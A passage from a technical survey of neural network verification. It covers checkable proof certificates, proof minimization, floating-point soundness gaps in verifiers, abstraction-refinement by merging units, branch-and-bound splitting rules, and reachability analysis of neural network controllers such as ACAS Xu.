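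Developers of SAT and SMT solvers faced the same problem. When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can output the clauses it learned. Each clause follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, and the last is a contradiction. A checker only has to confirm each step, so it can be a short program without any of the solver's search methods.

SMT solvers also have to justify their arithmetic. For linear inequalities, they can use a Farkas certificate, which is a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no common solution.

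### A certificate for the toy network

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) adapted this method to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each proof is a tree that matches the verifier's search. Each branching point splits on one ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers.

For the toy network, with r1 and r2 as the outputs of the two ReLUs, the equations are:

(1) x1 + x2 − h1 = 0

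(2) x1 − x2 − h2 = 0

(3) r1 + r2 − y = 0

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input with y > 2.5. At each leaf, the checker multiplies the equations by the stored numbers and adds them to get one equation with 0 on the right-hand side. It then uses the bounds on the variables to find the largest value the left-hand side could have. If that value is negative, the left-hand side can't equal 0, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

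| Leaf | Multipliers for (1), (2), (3) | Combined equation | Largest value of the left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | 0, 0, 1 | r2 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 1, 0, 1 | x1 + x2 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 1, 1, 1 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The first row uses the bound r2 ≤ 2, which follows from equation (2) and the ReLU together. Equation (2) implies h2 ≤ 2, and the ReLU then gives r2 ≤ 2. The proof stores a step like this as a lemma, with the multipliers that prove h2 ≤ 2 and the name of the ReLU rule that gives the new bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

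The checker must also confirm that the proof starts from the right query and that every split covers both states of a ReLU in the network. All of these checks use only additions, multiplications and comparisons. Marabou does the harder work of finding the multipliers by recording how it derived each bound and updating that record as simplex runs.

### The size of the proofs

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou proved 113. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed, in under 20 seconds per leaf, that the 77 rejected leaves contained no counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

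Producing the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving. The 5.7% doesn't include the slowdown from turning off some bound-propagation methods, which the team had to do because those methods could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the proof does not cover that step.

Memory is a bigger problem, because a search tree and its proof can both grow exponentially with the number of units. A method that always gave short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, therefore looked for parts of the proof to delete.

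Their method works backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas that leaf uses, and deletes the rest. It can also drop a lemma that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the first row of the table above, for example, any upper bound on r2 below 2.5 would still make the total negative. If the verifier already had the bound r2 ≤ 2.4, the lemma r2 ≤ 2 would be unnecessary.

The next table gives averages before and after this reduction. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists, for leaves and lemmas together.

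| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 2.6 s | 87 → 93 s |
| Digit classifier with 1,750 ReLUs | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
| Small network with max pooling | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 61 → 60 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | 0.55 → 0.58 s |
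| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |

These averages leave out queries that some version of the tool could not finish. Without the reduction, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit. When the tool deleted only the unused lemmas, none did, and the number of proved queries rose from 82 to 107, but 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, the test included all four competition benchmarks that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle.

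### Checking the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also be wrong. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution.

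Desmartin and colleagues ran the Imandra checker on 456 proofs, all smaller than 5 megabytes, about networks with 137 and 32 ReLUs, and it accepted every one. On average, Marabou took about 5.5 seconds to solve a query, and its own checker took at most 0.03 seconds. The Imandra checker averaged about 25 seconds for the larger network and 27 for the smaller. They suspect that it takes longer mainly because of exact arithmetic and slow data structures.

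The guarantee is also incomplete, because the soundness proof does not yet cover the ReLU lemmas. The test ran with these lemmas switched off. Marabou needs them to handle larger networks, so the strongest form of checking currently applies only to small ones.

Another option is to prove a verifier's bounding rules correct once, instead of checking each answer. According to a talk at SPLASH 2025, a programming conference, experts still write such proofs by hand, which slows the development of new verifiers. Even with such a proof, the code that applies the rules could still contain mistakes.

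### Proofs from branch-and-bound tools

The leading verifiers use bound propagation rather than simplex, so they don't produce Marabou's multipliers as they go. Duong and colleagues, two of whom built NeuralSAT, designed a simpler format for them. A proof lists only the combinations of unit states at the leaves. For the toy network it would have three entries:

- h1 inactive
- h1 active, h2 inactive
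- h1 active, h2 active

The checker first confirms that the entries form a complete tree. It then writes each leaf as a mixed-integer program and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution. The checker has only 800 lines of code, but it relies on Gurobi, which is large and uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker therefore guards against mistakes in the verifier's search and bounds, but not errors in Gurobi.

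This is a weaker guarantee than a Farkas certificate gives, but the method handles larger networks. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports a test on 400 true properties of 16 image networks, with up to 3,920 units and 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT and the new checker together finished 363 within the 1,000-second limit, while Marabou and its checker finished 70. Much of that gap comes from the verifiers, since NeuralSAT solves far more of these problems than Marabou. A fairer comparison ran both checkers on the same 54 problems, all of which Marabou had solved. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

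The proofs are much smaller than Marabou's because Gurobi redoes the work at each leaf. NeuralSAT's trees averaged 95 leaves and α,β-CROWN's averaged 230, but α,β-CROWN's leaves were easier to check because fewer of their units were still undecided. The format records splits on ReLUs but not on inputs, and the test did not include ACAS Xu or networks with residual connections.

In principle, bound-propagation tools could produce Farkas certificates too. Their slopes and β multipliers already describe how to combine inequalities into a bound, so a checker could repeat that calculation exactly. The proof would also have to include the slopes for every hidden-layer bound, which would make it much larger.

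### Proofs about a simplified network

A verifier can also save time by proving the property for a smaller network that allows every output of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) splits the certificate into two parts. One shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the other shows that it allows every output of the original.

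Suppose we replace the output of the toy network's second unit with an unknown number t between 0 and 2. The proof that y ≤ 4.5 then has two parts. The first shows that r1 + t is at most 4.5, and the second shows that r2 always lies between 0 and 2. This simplification is too rough to prove the usual property, y ≤ 2.5, because it allows y to reach 4, so the verifier would have to restore some detail.

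The smaller network contains ranges where an ordinary network has fixed numbers, so Elboher and colleagues also have to translate it into a form Marabou accepts. They expect the method to produce smaller proofs, but describe it as work in progress and report no experiments.

### Exact proofs and rounded computation

Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier and the network's code. A checker that uses exact arithmetic catches the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's, because it proves a statement about exact equations rather than the code that runs the network.

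Suppose a network adds 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent 16,777,217, so a program that adds the numbers from left to right rounds the first sum to 16,777,216 and returns 0, while a program that starts with the last two numbers returns the exact answer, 1.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used this kind of effect to hide a backdoor from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The verifier declared the network robust, although a trigger in the input could change the network's answer. The attacker must control the weights, and some of them must differ greatly in size. The team also found that small random changes to the weights could disable the backdoor.

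In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard attacked networks without changing their weights. They looked for images that a complete verifier only just certified as robust, then for permitted changes to those images that made the real code classify them differently. An attacker therefore has to be able to choose an image very close to the limit of what the verifier can certify.

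A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed code. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed this in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) with networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These attacks again require control over the weights.

Rounding matters much less when the weights are ordinary and the property holds by a comfortable margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result of each addition in the toy network by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. The total error in y is less than one millionth, while the property holds with a margin of 0.5. The risk from rounding is greatest for properties that barely hold and for networks from an untrusted source.

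### Wrong answers in tests and competitions

It is hard to measure how often verifiers are wrong, because nobody knows the right answer to many difficult queries. A false claim of proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench provides test networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks don't find, so a tool that claims a proof where a counterexample was planted must be wrong. SoundnessBench reports that this exposed bugs in leading verifiers. A tool that passes the test may still be unsound.

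Rounding also caused disputes at VNN-COMP 2025. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell just short of violating the property. The tolerance changed the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place.

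The tolerance also affects which answers count as incorrect. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers tested each counterexample by recomputing its output with one standard program, onnxruntime, and ignored the output the tool reported. When tools disagree, a tiny rounding difference can therefore decide which of them is penalised for a wrong answer. An "incorrect" result in the competition may come from a real bug or from a property whose truth depends on the machine.

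### What the remedies cost

One remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the bounds slightly wider and adds work to each operation. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic. Its third place in the competition suggests that a verifier can use outward rounding and still perform well, though the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the rounding.

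Outward rounding covers the deployed code only if the verifier does the operations in the same order and at the same precision as that code. In the example with 16,777,216, a verifier that adds from left to right gets a range of 0 to 2, which includes both possible answers. One that adds the two large numbers first gets exactly 1 and misses the 0. To cover any order, the verifier has to add a margin that grows with the number and size of the terms. Bit-precise software verifiers avoid this problem by modelling the actual code, but they handle only small networks.

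Networks that use only integers are another option, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number exceeds the available range. However, developers have to convert the network to integers, which can reduce its accuracy, and the verifier has to model the conversion's rounding steps exactly.

Checked proofs could also allow for rounding in the deployed network. At each leaf of the toy proof, the left-hand side falls short of 0 by 0.5. The contradiction would therefore still hold if the rounding errors in the three equations, times their multipliers, added up to less than 0.5. A checker already calculates this margin, so it would only need reliable limits on the rounding errors in the leaves and in the lemmas they use. The proof formats described here treat the network's equations as exact and have no place for such limits.

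## Did counterexample-guided abstraction refinement carry over?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) has so far saved time mainly on small, fully connected ReLU networks. The verifier simplifies a network, checks the simpler version, and restores detail when a counterexample does not hold for the original network. The strongest verifiers keep the whole network and refine its bounds instead, which some researchers regard as another form of CEGAR.

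### How the loop works on a program

Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced CEGAR in 2000. For programs, it is usually combined with predicate abstraction, which discards the variables' exact values and tracks only whether a few chosen statements about them, called predicates, are true.

The three-line program from the first section puts the larger of a and b into m. Suppose the verifier tracks the predicates a ≤ 10, b ≤ 10 and m ≤ 10. None of these involves d, so after the last line, m := b + d, the verifier has to allow for m being above 10. It therefore reports a path to failure in which the first line runs, d is not negative, the last line runs, and m ends above 10.

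Next, the verifier uses an SMT solver to check whether any real values could follow this path. None can, because the first line makes b + d equal to a, which is at most 10, and the last line sets m to b + d. The three predicates could not express the fact that rules out this path, b + d ≤ 10, so the verifier adds it as a fourth. In the second round, b + d ≤ 10 holds in both cases, as it did in the analysis with polyhedra, so the last line gives m ≤ 10, which completes the proof.

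The false counterexample was useful because it was a path rather than a single input. A path stands for every input that would follow it, and the reason it is impossible usually involves only a few statements. Here, one new predicate ruled out the path for all values of a and b, along with the path through the other case.

### The first network version

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) applied a similar loop to a network that predicts a robot arm's position from the angles of its six joints. This was an early attempt to verify a neural network, though Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski with the first method, which handled networks with one hidden layer.

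The robot network used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Pulina and Tacchella replaced it with a series of steps. Between inputs of 0 and 1, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, so a single step allows any output in that range. Two steps of half the width allow 0.5 to 0.62 and 0.62 to 0.73. If a solver proves that the version with steps is safe, the network is safe too. If the solver returns a false counterexample, the method makes the steps narrower and tries again.

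According to the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), Pulina and Tacchella's network had only three hidden units and was trained on 141 examples. The post also explains that they called their method "counterexample-triggered" rather than "counterexample-guided" because a false counterexample causes a refinement but has no influence on where it happens. They also added false counterexamples to the training data, which gave a network whose outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

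### Merging units

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, simplified the network by merging its units. The merged network must never give a smaller output than the original, so that if its output stays below a limit, the original's does too.

To make abstraction possible, the method first replaces each hidden unit with up to four copies. It gives every copy the original's incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights among the copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value always moves the network's output in the same direction. The new network computes the same function but can have four times as many hidden units, or as many as 1,200 for an ACAS Xu network.

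The tool can then merge any two units in the same layer that have the same sign and the same direction of effect:

- Each incoming weight of the merged unit is the larger of the two original weights if raising the units raises the output, and the smaller if it lowers the output.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

Merging as far as possible leaves at most four units in each hidden layer.

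In the toy network, both hidden units have an outgoing weight of 1, so they already belong to the same class and need no copies. Their incoming weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The larger weight for each input is 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is:

y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2)

The rule works only if the values entering the layer are not negative. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the merged network gives 0 and the original gives 2, so the merge would be unsound on the usual input range. Layers that follow a ReLU meet this condition, but the first layer may not, because a network's inputs can be negative. A verifier can shift the inputs so that they start at 0, though the merged toy network then becomes 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2), which can reach 8.

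Suppose instead that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The original network's maximum is still 2, so y ≤ 2.5 is true. The merged network reaches 4 at x1 = x2 = 1, where the original gives 2, so this counterexample is false and the tool has to refine.

A refinement step separates one original unit from the merged unit that contains it. To score each original unit, the tool multiplies the change in each incoming weight caused by merging by the difference between the original and merged units' values on the counterexample. The largest product is the unit's score, and the tool separates the unit with the highest score. In the toy network, the first unit scores 0 because merging changed neither its weights nor its value. The second unit's weight for x2 went from −1 to 1, and its value went from 0 to 2, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Separating it restores the original network, so the merge has saved nothing.

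With only two units, no other outcome was possible. In a larger network, the loop may stop while many units are still merged. In the worst case, the loop ends with the original network, so it always finishes if the underlying verifier does.

### The ACAS Xu comparison

Elboher and colleagues added this loop to Marabou and compared it with Marabou alone, allowing 20 hours per query. The first test covered two properties on each of the 45 networks. The second covered local robustness for changes of up to 0.1 around 20 inputs per network. Each original network has 310 nodes, including inputs and outputs.

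| | Two properties | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final merged network | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The medians leave out failures because they cover only queries that both versions solved. On the robustness queries, merging was usually far faster but failed on 88 more than the other version did.

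In the first test, the verifier solved 23 more queries with merging than without it, even though the final networks were larger than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original units were still merged. Merging may also reduce the number of unstable units, because taking the larger weights makes a unit more likely to be always active, and taking the smaller ones makes it more likely to be always inactive. In the toy example with inputs between 0 and 1, the second unit is unstable, but the merged unit is always active.

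These results compare an early version of Marabou with and without merging. Merging made that slow verifier much faster, but the comparison doesn't show that it would help the best current tools, which solve every ACAS Xu query in the competition within two minutes.

### Other ways to simplify a network

Later methods were designed to lose less precision. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) describes NARv, a tool that removes units as well as merging them, and reports that it was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the tool by Elboher and colleagues. It cut Marabou's running time by up to 86.3% and Planet's by up to 78%. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen and colleagues, 2022) also addresses the problem that earlier methods often produce networks too abstract to be useful. With a version for convolutional networks, which removes connections and restores them when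 necessary, Marabou could realistically solve 13% more queries.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) shrinks a network by grouping units that behave alike on a sample of inputs. Those units may behave differently on other inputs, so a result about the smaller network applies to the original only if there are limits on the error that grouping introduces.

Another approach uses each unit's bounds over the inputs being verified. Elboher and colleagues' 2025 work on proofs for simplified networks describes how the verifier CORA removes units with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything those units could have contributed. The previous section used this kind of abstraction when it replaced the output of the toy network's second unit with an unknown number. With inputs between 0 and 1, it gives y ≤ 3, which is tighter than the y ≤ 4 from merging by weights but still too weak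 to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Merging is also used outside ordinary verification queries. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses it to search for sets of input features that determine a network's answer, no matter how the other features change within a given limit. Any set that determines the merged network's answer also determines the original network's answer.

Predicate abstraction itself works for networks that choose actions, such as those that carry out a plan. The verifier groups the states of the surrounding system by predicates and looks for a path to an unsafe state. Vinzent and colleagues (2023) explain that such a path can be false because the network would choose a different action at some step, even though the system allows that step. This problem does not arise in ordinary predicate abstraction. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* extends CEGAR to handle these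 cases and find the predicates automatically, and reports significant advantages over translating the problem for an existing model checker. The method simplifies the surrounding system rather than the network, so its counterexamples are still paths.

### Do networks have too few redundant units?

The evidence only partly supports the explanation that merging saves little because trained networks have few redundant units. *DeepAbstract* reports that its reduced networks were almost as accurate as the originals, and that larger networks shrank by a greater proportion, so many units are redundant on typical inputs. But a sound merge must account for every input in the query, including the few on which two units differ.

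How much precision merging loses therefore depends heavily on the size of the input region. If x2 is always 0, the two units of the toy network are identical and merging them loses nothing. If x1 lies between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, the merged network's maximum is 2.2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without refinement. The earlier merge failed because x2 could be as large as 1.

The ACAS Xu results fit this pattern, with an average of 104 nodes for robustness around single inputs and 385 for the broader properties. However, Elboher and colleagues chose robustness queries in which the best advisory was well ahead of the second best. That wide margin also lets a rougher network succeed, so the size of the region may not explain the whole difference.

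### What a false counterexample leaves out

A false counterexample is also less useful for guiding refinement in a network than in a program. It is a single input, and a refinement that corrects the output there may leave the same error at a neighbouring input. Elboher and colleagues note that one refinement step may not remove the counterexample that prompted it, and that several different steps may each remove it.

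The error in a merged network also usually has no short explanation. The impossible path in the program depended on one relation between b, d and a, but a merged network's excess output is a sum of small errors from many units, and the refinement rule can only estimate which of them matters most. The rule's score also ignores a unit's outgoing weights, so a unit with a large error can score highly even if it barely affects the output.

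### Is branch and bound a form of CEGAR?

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue that branch and bound should itself work as a CEGAR loop. The linear bounds are the abstraction, a point where they allow a violation is the counterexample, and splitting on a unit is the refinement. They call existing splitting rules "blind" because these rules do not use the counterexample.

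Branch and bound resembles CEGAR, but it is forty years older and refines differently. The merging tool changes the whole network and runs the verifier again, whereas a split in branch and bound affects only one subproblem and keeps the results for the others. When counterexamples don't guide the splits, the two methods share only the general idea of adding detail after a failed proof.

Li and colleagues added that guidance to α,β-CROWN. Their rule finds the input where the linear bound on the output is worst, which takes almost no extra computation. For each unit whose upper line contributes to the bound, it calculates how far that line lies above the real ReLU at this input and multiplies the gap by the unit's influence on the bound. The verifier splits on the unit with the largest product.

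On the toy network with inputs between −1 and 1, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, which is largest at x1 = 1 for any value of x2. If the verifier picks x2 = −1, then h1 = 0 and h2 = 2. The upper line allows the first unit to output 1 where the ReLU gives 0, but it is exact for the second, so the verifier splits on h1. If it picks x2 = 1, the same calculation leads it to split on h2. In this example, the choice of unit depends entirely on which of the equally bad counterexamples the verifier happens to pick.

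The tests compared this rule with BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB, which tries several splits before choosing one. Neither uses a counterexample. The table gives the average number of branches and the average time per query.

| Image network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
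| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

A few hard queries heavily influence these averages. On CIFAR-10 Wide, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of queries, but its average was higher. FSB used the fewest branches on all four networks and was fastest on three.

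In another test, Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at the counterexample. The average number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on CIFAR-10 Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on CIFAR-10 Wide, so the counterexample was useful. How the rule measures each unit's influence mattered much more. When they kept the counterexample but took the influence from the real network's gradients rather than from the linear bounds, the average on CIFAR-10 Deep rose from 8 to more than 300,000.

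## Did reachability analysis carry over to networks that control physical systems?

Reachability analysis works for neural network controllers only in restricted settings. Current tools can prove that a small network keeps a vehicle or robot safe for a few seconds, if the equations describing the machine are right. The basic procedure is the same as for conventional controllers, but it is hard to pass a set of states through the network without losing the connection between each state and the network's response to it.

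### Reachable sets of hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines continuous change, described by differential equations, with sudden switches. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes continuously but the heater is either on or off. Suppose the room starts between 19 and 19.5 degrees, and the heater adds between 0.1 and 0.2 degrees per minute. After one minute, the temperature is between 19.1 and 19.7 degrees. Reachability analysis repeats this calculation from each new range. When part of a range reaches the temperature at which the heater switches off, the analysis switches to the equations for a cooling room for that part. If no range includes an unsafe temperature, the room is safe for the period analysed.

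With nonlinear equations, tools usually can't compute the reachable set exactly. As in abstract interpretation, they enclose it in a larger set, so the analysis is sound but incomplete.

### One step with a network in the loop

Engineers call the controlled system the plant. A network controller usually reads the plant's state at fixed intervals, and its output stays in force until the next reading. Each step of the analysis has three parts:

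1. Take the set of possible states at the time of the reading.
2. Compute the set of outputs the network can give for those states.
3. Apply the plant's equations to these states and outputs for one control period, which gives the next set of states.

The toy network can serve as a controller. Let x1 be a vehicle's distance from a wall in metres, and keep x2 at 0. For positive x1, the network's output is then y = 2·x1. Each second, the vehicle moves y/4 metres towards the wall:

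new x1 = x1 − y/4

The vehicle therefore halves its distance from the wall every second and never reaches it. If it starts between 0.8 and 1 metre away, it moves between 0.4 and 0.5 metres in the first second. A tool that stores only these two ranges has to include the cases where a vehicle at 0.8 metres moves 0.5 and one at 1 metre moves 0.4. It therefore computes that the vehicle will be 0.3 to 0.6 metres away, although the true range is 0.4 to 0.5.

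| Time | True distance | Distance computed from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 s | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 s | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 s | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

After two seconds, the tool can no longer rule out a collision. Its bounds on the network's output are exact for each input range, so a better network verifier would not help. The error comes from treating the distance and the movement as independent, and it grows because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged range.

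### Shapes that keep the dependence

A zonotope is enough for this example. If x1 = 0.9 + 0.1·e, with e between −1 and 1, then y = 1.8 + 0.2·e and the new x1 is 0.45 + 0.05·e. This gives the exact range, 0.4 to 0.5, because x1 and y use the same e. Controllers with unstable units and plants with nonlinear equations need more flexible shapes.

A star set is a zonotope whose error terms can satisfy any list of linear inequalities, instead of each just lying between −1 and 1. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points of this form:

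x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is the centre, the v's are fixed vectors and the α's are the error terms. A linear layer or a linear plant equation changes only c and the v's, so the result is exact. At an unstable ReLU, a tool can split the star into an active and an inactive part by adding an inequality to each. This is also exact, but the number of stars can double with every split. The tool can instead keep one star and enclose the ReLU in Planet's triangle.

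A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For example, when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, sin(x) equals x to within 0.00017. Later steps substitute one polynomial into another, so the result still depends explicitly on the starting state. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN, combines Taylor models of the plant with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but uses zonotopes for the network.

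A polynomial zonotope, the shape CORA uses, allows powers and products of error terms, so it can describe curved sets. If x = e, it can store the pair (x, x²) exactly as (e, e²). An ordinary zonotope needs a new, independent term for x², so it also includes points off the curve.

These shapes make the error grow more slowly, but a tool still has to enlarge the set whenever a function doesn't fit the shape exactly.

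### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for continuous and hybrid systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. In 2026, four tools attempted the category's 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table gives running times in seconds for three of the tools. A dash means the tool gave no proof or counterexample for the full problem.

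| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Period covered | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | proved | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 3 layers | 20 s | proved | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Same cart, two smooth controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s | proved | 2.4; 4.7 | 5.9; 7.1 | 0.1; 0.1 |
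| Simple car (unicycle model) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | proved | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 1 s | proved | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not given | 1 s | proved | – | 67 | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | not given | 0.4 s | false | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | not given | 2 s | false | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
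| Orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | proved | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | proved | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s | depends on the case | under 0.4 | under 0.4 | under 0.4 |
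| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | open | – | – | – |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | not given | 10 s | open | – | – | – |

None of the controllers has more than a thousand units. For vertical collision avoidance, the tools used a fixed rule for how the pilot responds to each advisory, but the full benchmark allows several responses. With the worst response at each step, the aircraft was safe for only one of the four initial climb rates.

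Much of the running time comes from splitting the starting set, as in branch and bound. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. Training makes a large difference here too: CORA needed 412 seconds for the navigation controller with ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states.

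The pole-balancing controller reads the state every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis must pass through the network 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the enclosures too large. CORA succeeded only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and the organisers say the problem went unsolved because this condition is nonlinear. That is probably not the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set itself grew out of control.

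In the first competition, in 2019, three tools verified fewer than two of five benchmarks on average (Manzanas Lopez, 2024). The tools had achieved most of today's results by 2024, and progress has been slow since. Manzanas Lopez (2025) reports one additional verified case on the same 12 benchmarks, and the 2026 results are essentially unchanged. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum rose from 25 minutes in 2024 to 40, then fell to 14. Because the benchmarks stayed the same, we can't tell from these results whether the tools now handle larger controllers.

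Another regular entrant, NNV, did not take part in 2026, but has a new version, NNV3. Tumlin and colleagues extend star sets to video, three-dimensional scans, graph-structured data and networks whose weights are uncertain. In one test, the weights in one layer of a digit classifier could vary by up to 0.2% of their range. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 can also check fairness properties and give statistical guarantees, based on sampling, for networks too large for a proof. These additions mostly concern networks in isolation, and NNV's support for controllers dates from earlier versions.

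### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu properties in the first section each concern a single run of a network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the complete system prevents collisions. The system gives an advisory every second, and each advisory affects which of the 45 networks runs next.

The analysis favours the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. A collision here means a near miss, with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. Every encounter starts more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The aircraft can fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200.

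Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before each network run. This leaves finitely many inputs to consider, so the analysis can run the network on each one instead of computing bounds. It has four steps:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets, each with a particular last advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
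2. Compute the exact set of states one second earlier. Star sets can do this because the motion is linear once the advisory is known.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in that set, and keep the states where they give the required advisory.
4. Repeat from those states until none remain or the aircraft are out of range of each other.

If no path leads back to a valid start, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, the method replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, the method tries again with a finer grid.

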